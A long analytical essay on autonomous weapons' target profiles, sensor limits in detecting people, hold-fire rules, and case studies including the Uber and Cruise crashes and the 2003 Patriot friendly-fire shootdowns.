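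Nobody, including the user, can read a learned profile the way they can read a threshold such as "more than 150 kg". Minor and colleagues point out that software could be extremely good at recognizing tanks while its user has little idea what else it would identify as a tank.

### Why most matches can be wrong

A profile that performs well can still select mostly civilian vehicles. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass along a road, 20 of them military and 980 civilian. The profile matches 95% of the military vehicles and 3% of the civilian ones, which gives 19 correct matches and about 29 wrong ones. Only about 39% of its matches are therefore correct. The maker could truthfully advertise that the weapon ignores 97% of civilian vehicles, but wrong matches still outnumber correct ones because far more civilian vehicles use the road.

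The result changes with the profile and, even more, with the traffic. All the figures below are invented too.

| Case | Right matches | Wrong matches | Matches that are correct | Military vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles | 19 | about 29 | about 39% | 1 |
| Same traffic, narrower profile (matches 70% of military and 0.5% of civilian vehicles) | 14 | about 5 | about 74% | 6 |
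| 200 military and 800 civilian vehicles, original profile | 190 | 24 | about 89% | 10 |
| 20 military vehicles and no civilian ones, original profile | 19 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Moyes makes the same point without numbers. If a single-shot weapon homes in on engine heat, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. He also warns against testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. That test would produce the 95% in the example but not the 3%, which accounts for all the wrong matches.

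An average can also hide who is at risk. The 29 wrong matches might be scattered at random among the 980 civilian vehicles. But suppose 31 of those vehicles are trucks of the model the enemy uses, as in the ICRC's example of fleeing civilians. The profile would match 95% of them, or about 29. The average is still 3%, but all of the danger falls on the families in those trucks, and nearly every one of them is at risk.

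### Keeping civilians out of the area

Most autonomous weapons in use avoid this problem because there are few or no civilians nearby to mistake for targets. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use them only against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships. They use most of them only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, or where barriers or other measures keep them out. Many are also fixed in one place. The setting makes up for the sensor's limits, as in the last row of the table.

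The choice of target can also help prevent mistaken attacks. The ICRC contrasts its truck example with a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine and is less likely to strike a merchant ship by mistake. Of the 154 systems with autonomous targeting that SIPRI counted in 2017, 49 could attack without direct human involvement. Most of those 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, and their users switched to autonomous mode only when people would have been too slow to respond. The ICRC considers mines an exception, since armies have used them with far fewer restrictions and with consequences for civilians that it calls unacceptable.

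Keeping people out of a zone has drawbacks. Fences decay, and the soldiers who watch them may have to flee. Brehm calls the practice a "work-around" that alters the world to suit the weapon. She worries that people found inside the zone will have to show that they are not targets, when the law requires the attacker to show that they are. Her objection is serious in a town but much weaker on the open sea around a warship.

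The ICRC sees these limits loosening and reports military interest in swarms, greater autonomy, and a wider range of targets and situations, including offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also lists increases in such weapons' operating time, area of operation, range of targets and numbers. The coalition notes in its summary that earlier sensor-triggered weapons were mostly defensive and often stood in one place beside their operators.

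Each of these changes weakens the protection the setting gives. If the weapon in the invented example watched the road until 10,000 vehicles had passed, it would make about 294 wrong matches with no change in its accuracy. Its performance is also harder to predict in wartime because, as the ICRC points out, the enemy will try to hack or deceive it.

### Would a richer profile be more selective?

Supporters of autonomy can reply that crude target profiles should be improved. Some governments expect better sensing and processing to make weapons more precise and reduce civilian harm. In 2019 Britain told the CCW talks that new technology could offer lower-yield, more precise weapons for use in cities. A comparison with artillery supports this view, because a shell aimed at a crossroads has no target profile, whereas a weapon with even a mediocre one would hold its fire if only a bicycle were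 there.

Combining sensors could greatly reduce false matches. Suppose the weapon in the example also needs a match from a second sensor, which is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes. It would then match about 18 of the 20 military vehicles and, on average, fewer than one of the 980 civilian ones. About 95% of its matches would be correct, up from 39%.

That calculation holds only if the mistakes are unrelated. If the wrong matches come from 31 civilian trucks of the same model as the military ones, a second sensor would match them too. The weapon would still make about 28 wrong matches, and only about 39% of its matches would be correct. Richer profiles can remove errors caused by noise, bad angles or confusion between different objects, but they cannot separate objects that differ only in who is inside unless some sensor can measure that.

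Precision also concerns only what the weapon aims at. Minor and colleagues give the example of a guided 2,000-pound bomb, which can land exactly where its users want and still destroy a whole building. A better profile may also encourage wider use. If a new profile halves the rate of wrong matches, but commanders trust it enough to use it where there is four times as much civilian traffic, the number of wrong matches will double.

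Another proposal is to add conditions that stop an attack. Moyes writes the general form as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". If the condition is a person near the target, this is a *hold-fire rule*. Moyes objects that an ambulance may be an ordinary van with its markings out of view, so it would not always match the protective profile. He also argues that the law presumes people and things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, while a list of protected signatures would protect them only if a sensor recognized them. He adds that commanders might use the rule to justify attacks they would otherwise have called off.

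Moyes finds the idea more manageable where few things can enter the scene and each has a clear signature. His example is a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The example depends on the crew not treating this safeguard as a reason to leave the system running or to watch it less closely.

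## How well can machines detect people?

A hold-fire rule protects only the people a weapon detects. For a weapon to detect someone, its sensor must record a signal from them, and its software must then classify that signal as a person. A wall prevents the first step by blocking signals from the people behind it. The second step can fail even when the person is in plain view. In 2018, a self-driving test car's software classified a woman on foot as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in the five and a half seconds before the car killed her.

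### What sensors record of a person

An ordinary camera records visible light reflected by skin and clothing. It gives the most detail, often including a person's posture and what they are carrying, but it needs light and responds to darkness differently from a human eye. The 2018 crash happened at night in Tempe, Arizona. Video from the car made the road look dim, but investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) visited at night and found that the street lamps lit it well enough.

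A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it works in complete darkness. People stand out when they are warmer or cooler than the ground behind them, but on a hot afternoon that difference can almost vanish. Even with good contrast, a distant person may appear only as a pale blob, and so may a sheep or a sun-warmed rock.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections to find an object's distance and speed, and it works in darkness and in most weather. A human body reflects much less than a car does, and many radars record too little detail to show its outline. Lidar does the same with laser light and captures shape far better. The car in Tempe carried eleven cameras, a lidar with a range of just over 100 metres, and eight radars that reached 180 metres in a narrow beam or 65 metres in a wide one.

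Walls and roofs block visible light and body heat. The metal body of a vehicle also blocks radar. Window glass lets visible light through but stops most thermal radiation, so a thermal camera pointed at a bus mainly records the temperature of its windows. Rescue teams have radars that can detect breathing under rubble, but they use them at close range and have time to wait, while an attacking weapon seldom does. Leaves cover parts of a body and break up its outline. Fog, rain and dust scatter light and weaken thermal signals, and the effect grows with distance.

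Any of these obstacles can prevent a machine from detecting people without leaving a sign in the data. An image of an empty house can be identical to one of the same house with a family asleep inside.

### How far away is a person still recognisable?

The farther away a person is, the fewer pixels they take up in an image. A common rule of thumb for how many pixels are enough to detect someone comes from the *Johnson criteria*, which John Johnson devised in 1958. The unit in these criteria is the cycle, a pair of lines, one dark and one light. A digital image needs at least two pixels to show one cycle.

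In the version Leachtenauer sets out for military vehicles, an observer needs about one cycle across the target's smallest dimension to detect it, four to recognise its type (such as a tank or a truck) and 6.4 to identify the model. At each threshold, the observer has only a 50% chance of success.

At 2 km, a camera with a 6-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide covers a strip about 210 metres across, or about 33 cm per pixel. A standing person half a metre wide and 1.8 metres tall fills roughly 1.5 by 5.5 pixels. At two pixels per cycle, that is 0.76 of a cycle across the body, below the detection threshold. The camera gets four cycles across the body only within about 380 metres. If it looks straight down, the body's smallest dimension is its depth from chest to back, about 30 cm, and the distance falls to about 230 metres.

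A second version of the criteria defines the target's size as its geometric mean, the square root of width times height, and uses lower thresholds of 0.75 and 3 cycles. Under this version, the same person has a size of 0.95 metres and appears much easier to find.

| Measure of the person | Cycles at 2 km | 50% chance of detection within | 50% chance of recognition within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dimension (0.5 m) | 0.76 | about 1,530 m | about 380 m |
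| Geometric mean (0.95 m) | 1.45 | about 3,860 m | about 965 m |

The two versions also give very different probabilities of detection. If *x* is the number of cycles divided by the number needed for a 50% chance, the chance of success is *x*^E / (1 + *x*^E), where the exponent E sets how steeply performance improves. With E at 3.73, one of several values Leachtenauer lists, an observer has a 27% chance of detecting the person at 2 km according to the first version and a 92% chance according to the second. Both versions describe vehicles, and a standing person is much narrower, so neither gives a distance at which an attacker could rely on the camera to detect a person.

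A 50% chance is also a low standard when a life depends on it. Raising the chance of recognition to 90% takes 1.8 times as many cycles with the same exponent, which cuts the first version's range from 380 metres to about 210. With an exponent of 1.73, also listed, it takes 3.56 times as many, and the range falls to about 110 metres.

These criteria describe human observers looking at a display, and specialists have largely moved on from them. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* (Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen, 2004) converts the old thresholds to the newer metric and notes that the detection threshold assumes an observer with no time limit. Smith and Birch, of Sandia National Laboratories, write that the original criteria do not accurately reflect current research, which takes account of weather, the contents of the scene and the target's position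 in it.

Software may do better or worse than these human observers. It doesn't tire, and it can combine many frames of video to pick out a small moving shape. But at 2 km a person covers about eight pixels, and a gatepost could look much the same.

A longer lens that gives the same camera a 1-degree view increases every distance in the table about sixfold, but at 2 km the image covers a strip only 35 metres wide. It shows the target much more clearly but misses somebody walking towards it from 50 metres away.

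### What a detector's score leaves out

Researchers test person detectors on aerial and thermal images in which someone has marked every visible person. They report recall, the share of those people that the software finds, and a measure of false alarms. They report both because software that reported a person in every part of every image would have a recall of 100%. The software gives each possible detection a confidence score, and an engineer sets the minimum score that counts. Lowering that minimum increases both recall and false alarms.

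A detector's test score covers only the people visible in the photographs. Labelers cannot mark a child under a roof or behind a hedge, so a detector can score 95% and still find far fewer than 95% of the people who were there.

Benchmarks usually count individual people, while a hold-fire rule depends on whether anyone is at the site. Suppose software has a 60% chance of finding each person, and three people are standing in the open. If its misses are unrelated, it has a 94% chance of finding at least one of them. If one roof hides all three, it will probably miss them all. False alarms also accumulate. Software that checks 1,000 patches of an empty scene, and is wrong about one patch in 10,000, will raise a false alarm in nearly 10% of empty scenes.

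A detector that scores well in one kind of place may not do so in another, as Shaya's tests on vehicles showed. Person detectors also learn from examples, so one trained mainly on upright pedestrians in European streets may be bad at detecting people lying in a field or sitting on a loaded cart.

Armed forces rarely publish the recall and false alarm rates of their targeting software, or the scenes used to measure those rates, so outsiders cannot check a claim that a particular weapon reliably detects people. The calculations below use invented rates, but the arithmetic holds for any detector.

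### Why "nobody detected" does not mean "nobody there"

Suppose an army considers 1,000 sites, and people are present at 100 of them. Its detector raises an alarm at 90% of the occupied sites (its recall) and at 5% of the empty ones. It therefore misses people at 10 occupied sites and correctly reports 855 of the 900 empty sites as empty. Of the 865 sites with no alarm, 10, or 1.2%, hold people.

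In general, if *p* is the share of sites with people, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of "empty" sites that hold people is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

A 1.2% risk per strike accumulates over many strikes. If the army strikes 100 sites that the detector reported empty, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one site holds people is about 69%.

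The result is much worse if the people are indoors. With a recall of 20%, the detector misses people at 80 of the 100 occupied sites, and 8.6% of the sites it reports as empty are occupied. If the army strikes 100 of the sites reported as empty, it is practically certain to hit at least one that is occupied. The detector can give the same report, "nobody detected", for a house as for an open field.

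A second scan, like a second sensor, helps only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Scanning again worked for Tendi in *Lower Decks*, but a roof hides the same people from every scan.

Better knowledge of the site can help more than a better detector. If the army has good reason to believe that only 1% of the sites are occupied, perhaps because it has watched the residents leave, then about 0.1% of the sites the original detector reports as empty will have people in them. The chance of hitting at least one occupied site in 100 strikes falls to roughly 10%. In a town where half the sites are occupied, 9.5% of the sites the same detector reports as empty will have people in them. A manufacturer can measure recall in advance, but the person who activates the weapon has to estimate how many sites are likely to be occupied.

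### The price of holding fire

Under a hold-fire rule, each detection cancels or delays an attack. Suppose an army plans 100 strikes, with people at 10 of the sites.

| Detector | Occupied sites struck | Strikes stopped needlessly | Strikes that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false alarms 5% | 1 | 4.5 | 86.5 |
| Recall 99%, false alarms 40% | 0.1 | 36 | 54.1 |
| People indoors: recall 20%, false alarms 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 93.5 |

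Without the rule, the army would strike all 10 occupied sites. The first detector prevents nine of those strikes and causes four or five needless stops, which looks like an excellent tradeoff. The second prevents most of the remaining strikes, but causes about 35 more needless stops for each additional strike it prevents.

How readily a weapon should stop when it might have detected a person depends on the harm a needless stop could do, so no single setting suits every weapon. If the target is a parked truck, the weapon can circle and look again a few minutes later. If the target is a missile heading for a crowded ship, a needless stop may let it kill the people aboard. A rule that prevents one death near the target could then cause a hundred elsewhere.

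A commander who loses more than a third of his strikes to false alarms also has a strong motive to raise the detector's threshold or switch it off. The third row shows the opposite danger. The rule seems to be working smoothly because almost every strike goes ahead, but eight of the ten occupied sites are hit.

Engineers have already made this trade-off in civilian machines, and two car crashes show the results. Detecting people is in some ways easier for cars than for weapons, because cars carry many sensors and have to recognise people only tens of metres away.

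### Tempe, 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 70 km/h. According to the NTSB, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The board's reconstruction lists how the software classified her from then on.

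| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
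| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had recorded the woman in time, but Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. As she walked steadily across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects, each with no history of movement. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's engineers had given pedestrians no default path across a road away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only after tracking somebody continuously as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

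The software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. When it ended, the software calculated that the hardest braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the crash. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

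The operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It also found that her crossing broke Arizona law and that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement, but said Uber should have anticipated people crossing there. The company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing in the middle of the road, but the software still could not handle such crossings.

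The car's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and nobody involved wished the woman harm. Her death is a civilian example of a machine killing without a breakdown or malice, which stories about armed spaceships seldom show.

A hold-fire rule that depended on the label "person" would not have protected the woman hit by Uber's self-driving test car. Stopping for any moving object whose label kept changing might have protected her, though it would also have caused more needless stops. There may have been fewer of these than Uber feared. After the crash, the company removed the software's delay before braking, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. It reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. In a simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the woman as a pedestrian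 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. Both results come from Uber, and the simulation tested the software on the scene its engineers had most reason to get right.

The NTSB's finding about a safeguard Uber had switched off is better supported. The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled to avoid possible radar interference. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard car of the same model and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. A simpler system with one narrow task could have done better than the elaborate one that replaced it, which is one reason to use separate hold-fire software that doesn't depend on the main targeting system.

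### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco correctly recognised a pedestrian, then lost track of her at a critical moment. Cruise (2024), the company that ran the taxi, released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's analysis is partly redacted and uses data supplied by Cruise.

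The taxi's software had labelled the woman as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the taxi hit her. She crossed its lane against a red signal and stopped in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan struck her at about 35 km/h and then fled. The taxi's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning software checked only whether either would cross the taxi's path, not whether a collision might throw one of them into its lane.

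The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof and threw her in front of the taxi. A body tumbling through the air looks little like a pedestrian, and within a second of the first impact the software was labelling and tracking her only intermittently. The taxi began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before it reached her, because it had detected something in the space ahead. It hit her at about 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, the taxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

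The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. Just before the impact, the lidars that fed its collision software had only her raised leg in view, so the software used an inaccurate position for her and registered a blow to the side of the car. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person and to pull over to the outermost lane after a blow to the side. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

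Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. The taxi finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Exponent found no evidence that broken sensors, hardware failures or software faults had contributed. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

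The collision software failed because it got the person's position wrong. Exponent rules out the missing label "pedestrian" as the cause, because the software treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a person, a precaution that the Uber system lacked. A weapon with a hold-fire rule would fail in the same way if it correctly detected somebody nearby but placed her outside the area the blast would reach.

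Neither crash shows how often such failures happen. Cruise's report describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's cars in more than five million miles of driving, though it cites the company for that figure. The two cases do provide a detailed record of how detection failed, but that record was not easy to obtain. In the first hours, Cruise staff drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not point it out when it briefed its regulators. Koopman (2024), who studied the crash using the published investigations, reports that Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%. The car survived with its recordings intact, but a munition that explodes on its target may leave no comparable record of who was there.

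### Recognising surrender

When a weapon's targets are people, detecting them is only the first step. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whether it would be ethical to use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender. If the weapon strikes soon after launch, its targets have little opportunity to surrender, so he does not think this inability rules it out. He thinks weapons that are highly autonomous, or that take a long time between launch and impact, are likely to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

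Neither an artillery shell nor a circling munition can recognise surrender. The shell lands perhaps a minute after the gunner judges the target, but a munition that has been circling for three hours may find people who surrendered two hours ago.

Recognising people's gestures is much harder than detecting people. Sensors have to record the position of arms and hands, which are far smaller than a body. The camera described earlier resolves a single cycle across a forearm only within about 300 metres. Software then has to interpret the gesture. Exponent's analysts had video of the San Francisco pedestrian from several cameras and as much time as they needed to replay it, but could say only that she seemed to be waving or signalling before the Nissan hit her, "possibly towards northbound traffic".

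One reply is that software can learn the standard gestures of surrender. Samsung's sentry gun could reportedly recognise raised arms, which might save lives at a fenced border where everyone knows what the gun responds to. It would not protect a wounded soldier who cannot lift his arms. Armies could instead agree on a signal for machines, such as a radio transmitter that surrendering soldiers switch on. But, as with Philip K. Dick's claws, people without the device would be unprotected, even though the law covers anyone who clearly surrenders.

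A stronger reply is that an uncrewed weapon can hold fire without putting anyone aboard at risk. A frightened soldier who is unsure whether an enemy is surrendering may shoot because he could die if he guesses wrong. Designers can set an uncrewed weapon to treat every doubtful case as a surrender. But false alarms are a problem here too. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 enemy soldiers the weapon encounters are surrendering, and it recognises 90% of surrenders and wrongly reports one for 5% of the other soldiers. It spares nine of the ten who are surrendering, but also about 50 who are still fighting, so only about 15% of the surrenders it reports are real. An army might accept that while it is winning comfortably, but soldiers under attack from those 50 would want the weapon to require clearer signs of surrender.

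Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that better recognition would be enough, because a targeting system may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a reason not to attack. Their example is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He has not surrendered and the law permits killing him, but a human soldier may hesitate. They add that something important can stop people from attacking even when they aren't looking for it, and that nobody could train a system on every such factor.

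Wood and Rebera's case is weak where they suggest that somebody would probably have written these human abilities into software if it were possible. The lack of such software shows only that nobody has managed it so far. Their practical point still holds, because a commander has to choose among the weapons that exist today. They also concede that a tired or overloaded commander makes mistakes, and may sometimes do better to give an autonomous system a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles and uncrewed aircraft, which cannot surrender.

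## What has happened when automated weapons failed to register people?

Missile defence can kill people, even though it looks like one of the safest jobs for an autonomous weapon because a missile carries nobody. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired at what their crews took for Iraqi missiles and destroyed two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Each time, the crew's display showed a missile, so they had no reason to ask whether anyone was aboard.

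The public record of the two shootings is unusually full because British and American investigators examined them and an Army psychologist later wrote about them at length. The accounts differ on important points, including whether a person or the machine launched the missiles that killed the Navy pilot.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. For each object the radar follows, the software keeps a "track", a running estimate of the object's position and motion, and labels it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, for example. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so they fly straight at the battery's own radar.

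Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the Patriot battery's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises the attack, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop and makes the battery an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition.

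The Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where air traffic is heavier and harder to tell apart. The Army fielded the Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step of an attack, so crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that the Army was very pleased with the Patriot after the war and began to rely on that mode. He argued for caution in a 1992 paper, but says it had no effect.

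According to Hawley, anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War already described close calls in which the Patriot's automatic mode had mislabelled friendly aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* quotes someone who spent two hours in a stifling chemical suit because returning American B-52 bombers had shown up on radar as Scuds. False alarms became rarer after the first eight days of the war, possibly because people's judgement improved or they adjusted their procedures.

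In 2003, the Patriots' task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles but had no assigned role against aircraft. A crew that followed its orders would therefore attack an aircraft only if it was mislabeled as a missile.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of a British board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A Tornado carrying a pilot and a navigator was returning from Iraq and had just begun to descend towards its base. The crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery electronically asked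 the object to identify itself and received no reply.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The crew had complied with the rules for self-defence.

The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how its crew used it. One of the five was the set of rules the software used to label tracks. The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification reply. These criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

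The problem is again a wide target profile. Broad criteria suit a battery that may have to fight anywhere, but they are dangerous beside a busy friendly air base, where aircraft descend day and night.

Identification failed at both the battery and the aircraft. Under "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a battery sends a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code called Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any request during the mission.

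The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, and some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. A Mode 4 reply would have stopped the software from labelling the Tornado a missile. The Mode 1 codes might not have saved it, because equipment without power may not have answered in either mode. The board still concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

The software treated the lack of a transponder reply as evidence of a missile. That is reasonable only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. If, hypothetically, one flight in 1,000 had a broken transponder, about 41 flights would have failed to reply, far more than the nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots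 engaged.

The British board also counted "autonomous" operation as a factor, but by this it meant that the battery was working largely on its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

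According to the Ministry's account, people launched this missile, so the Tornado's loss is not a clear case of an autonomous weapon killing people. But they based the decision on the software's label, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. Waiting would also have risked their lives, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been about to hit their battery.

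American and British officials differed in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command's investigation traced the misidentification to the failed transponder. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the British findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British account explains more, because the broken transponder only kept the aircraft from identifying itself, and it was classified as a missile because the criteria were broad enough to include a descending aircraft. The planners who wrote the return procedures could also have accounted for the Patriots' positions, which might have sent the Tornado home by a different route.

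### An American pilot makes the opposite mistake

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The pilot fired a missile and destroyed the battery, but nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board records that the Patriot was mistaken for an enemy anti-aircraft system.

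The F-16 pilot's error resembles that of the Patriot crew. Both believed a weapon was threatening them, had little time, and fired at their own side. A comparison between automated weapons and people has to include this case, although here the pilot failed to recognise the people on the ground as friends.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before a Patriot fired. Hawley says they left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then label and follow targets, but could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready".

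On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot missiles destroyed one of them near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two main accounts of how this happened.

The official account comes from a summary that US Central Command released more than 20 months after Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it as one. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

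In Hawley's account, the batteries were tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. It fired the Patriot's newest interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the missile.

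| Question | The Washington Post, on the official summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What were the batteries tracking? | The jet, mistaken for a missile | A missile that did not exist |
| What did the command centre order? | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to ready |
| What started the launch? | A human order to fire | Automatic mode, once a launcher was ready |
| What happened to the officer? | No disciplinary action against anyone | An Army board recommended a reprimand |

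Only the last row is easy to reconcile, since the Army may have decided not to follow its board's recommendation. The other differences affect what would have prevented White's death. If the software mislabelled the jet, better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might have saved him. If the track was false, better rules would not have revealed a pilot, because the software was analysing the movements of an object that did not exist. In that case, the weapon selected the jet only in the last moments of the interceptor's flight.

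Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, describes a mechanism that could explain parts of both accounts. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. When two similar radars follow the same aircraft, one may pick up the other's pulse and treat it as its own echo. This makes the measured time wrong, and an error of ten microseconds shifts the calculated distance by 1.5 kilometres. The radar then shows a "ghost", a track where nothing is flying. *Machine Failing* also links the F/A-18 shooting to ghost tracks from Patriot radars operating close together.

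If this happened, a real aircraft caused the two batteries to report a missile that did not exist, and their agreement was very weak evidence of a missile. Two radars of the same type that run the same software and interfere with each other's signals are likely to make the same mistakes, as the two sensors in the truck example did. The operators could not know this and reasonably took the agreement as confirmation.

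The evidence does not settle which account is right. Hawley had access to investigators and inquiry documents when he assessed the shootings for the Army in 2004, but *Patriot Wars* is a largely personal account that he published 13 years later. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says simply that the Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to the official version. But the official version does not explain how trained operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. The Defense Science Board says of the incidents in general that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

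If Hawley is right about the launchers, the new safeguard created a new danger. Standby gave the crew a chance to reconsider only if the person who ended it understood that the battery would then attack. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have left the battery ready but waiting. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. The Army board faulted the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley considers this hindsight because the crews had done what their training and their commanders had taught them.

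### What the Army knew beforehand

Interference between radars may have been hard to foresee, but the Army had evidence of other weaknesses. Hawley reports that the Patriot's software had mislabeled tracks in a series of operational tests. Later versions did not fully correct the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training. Many still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

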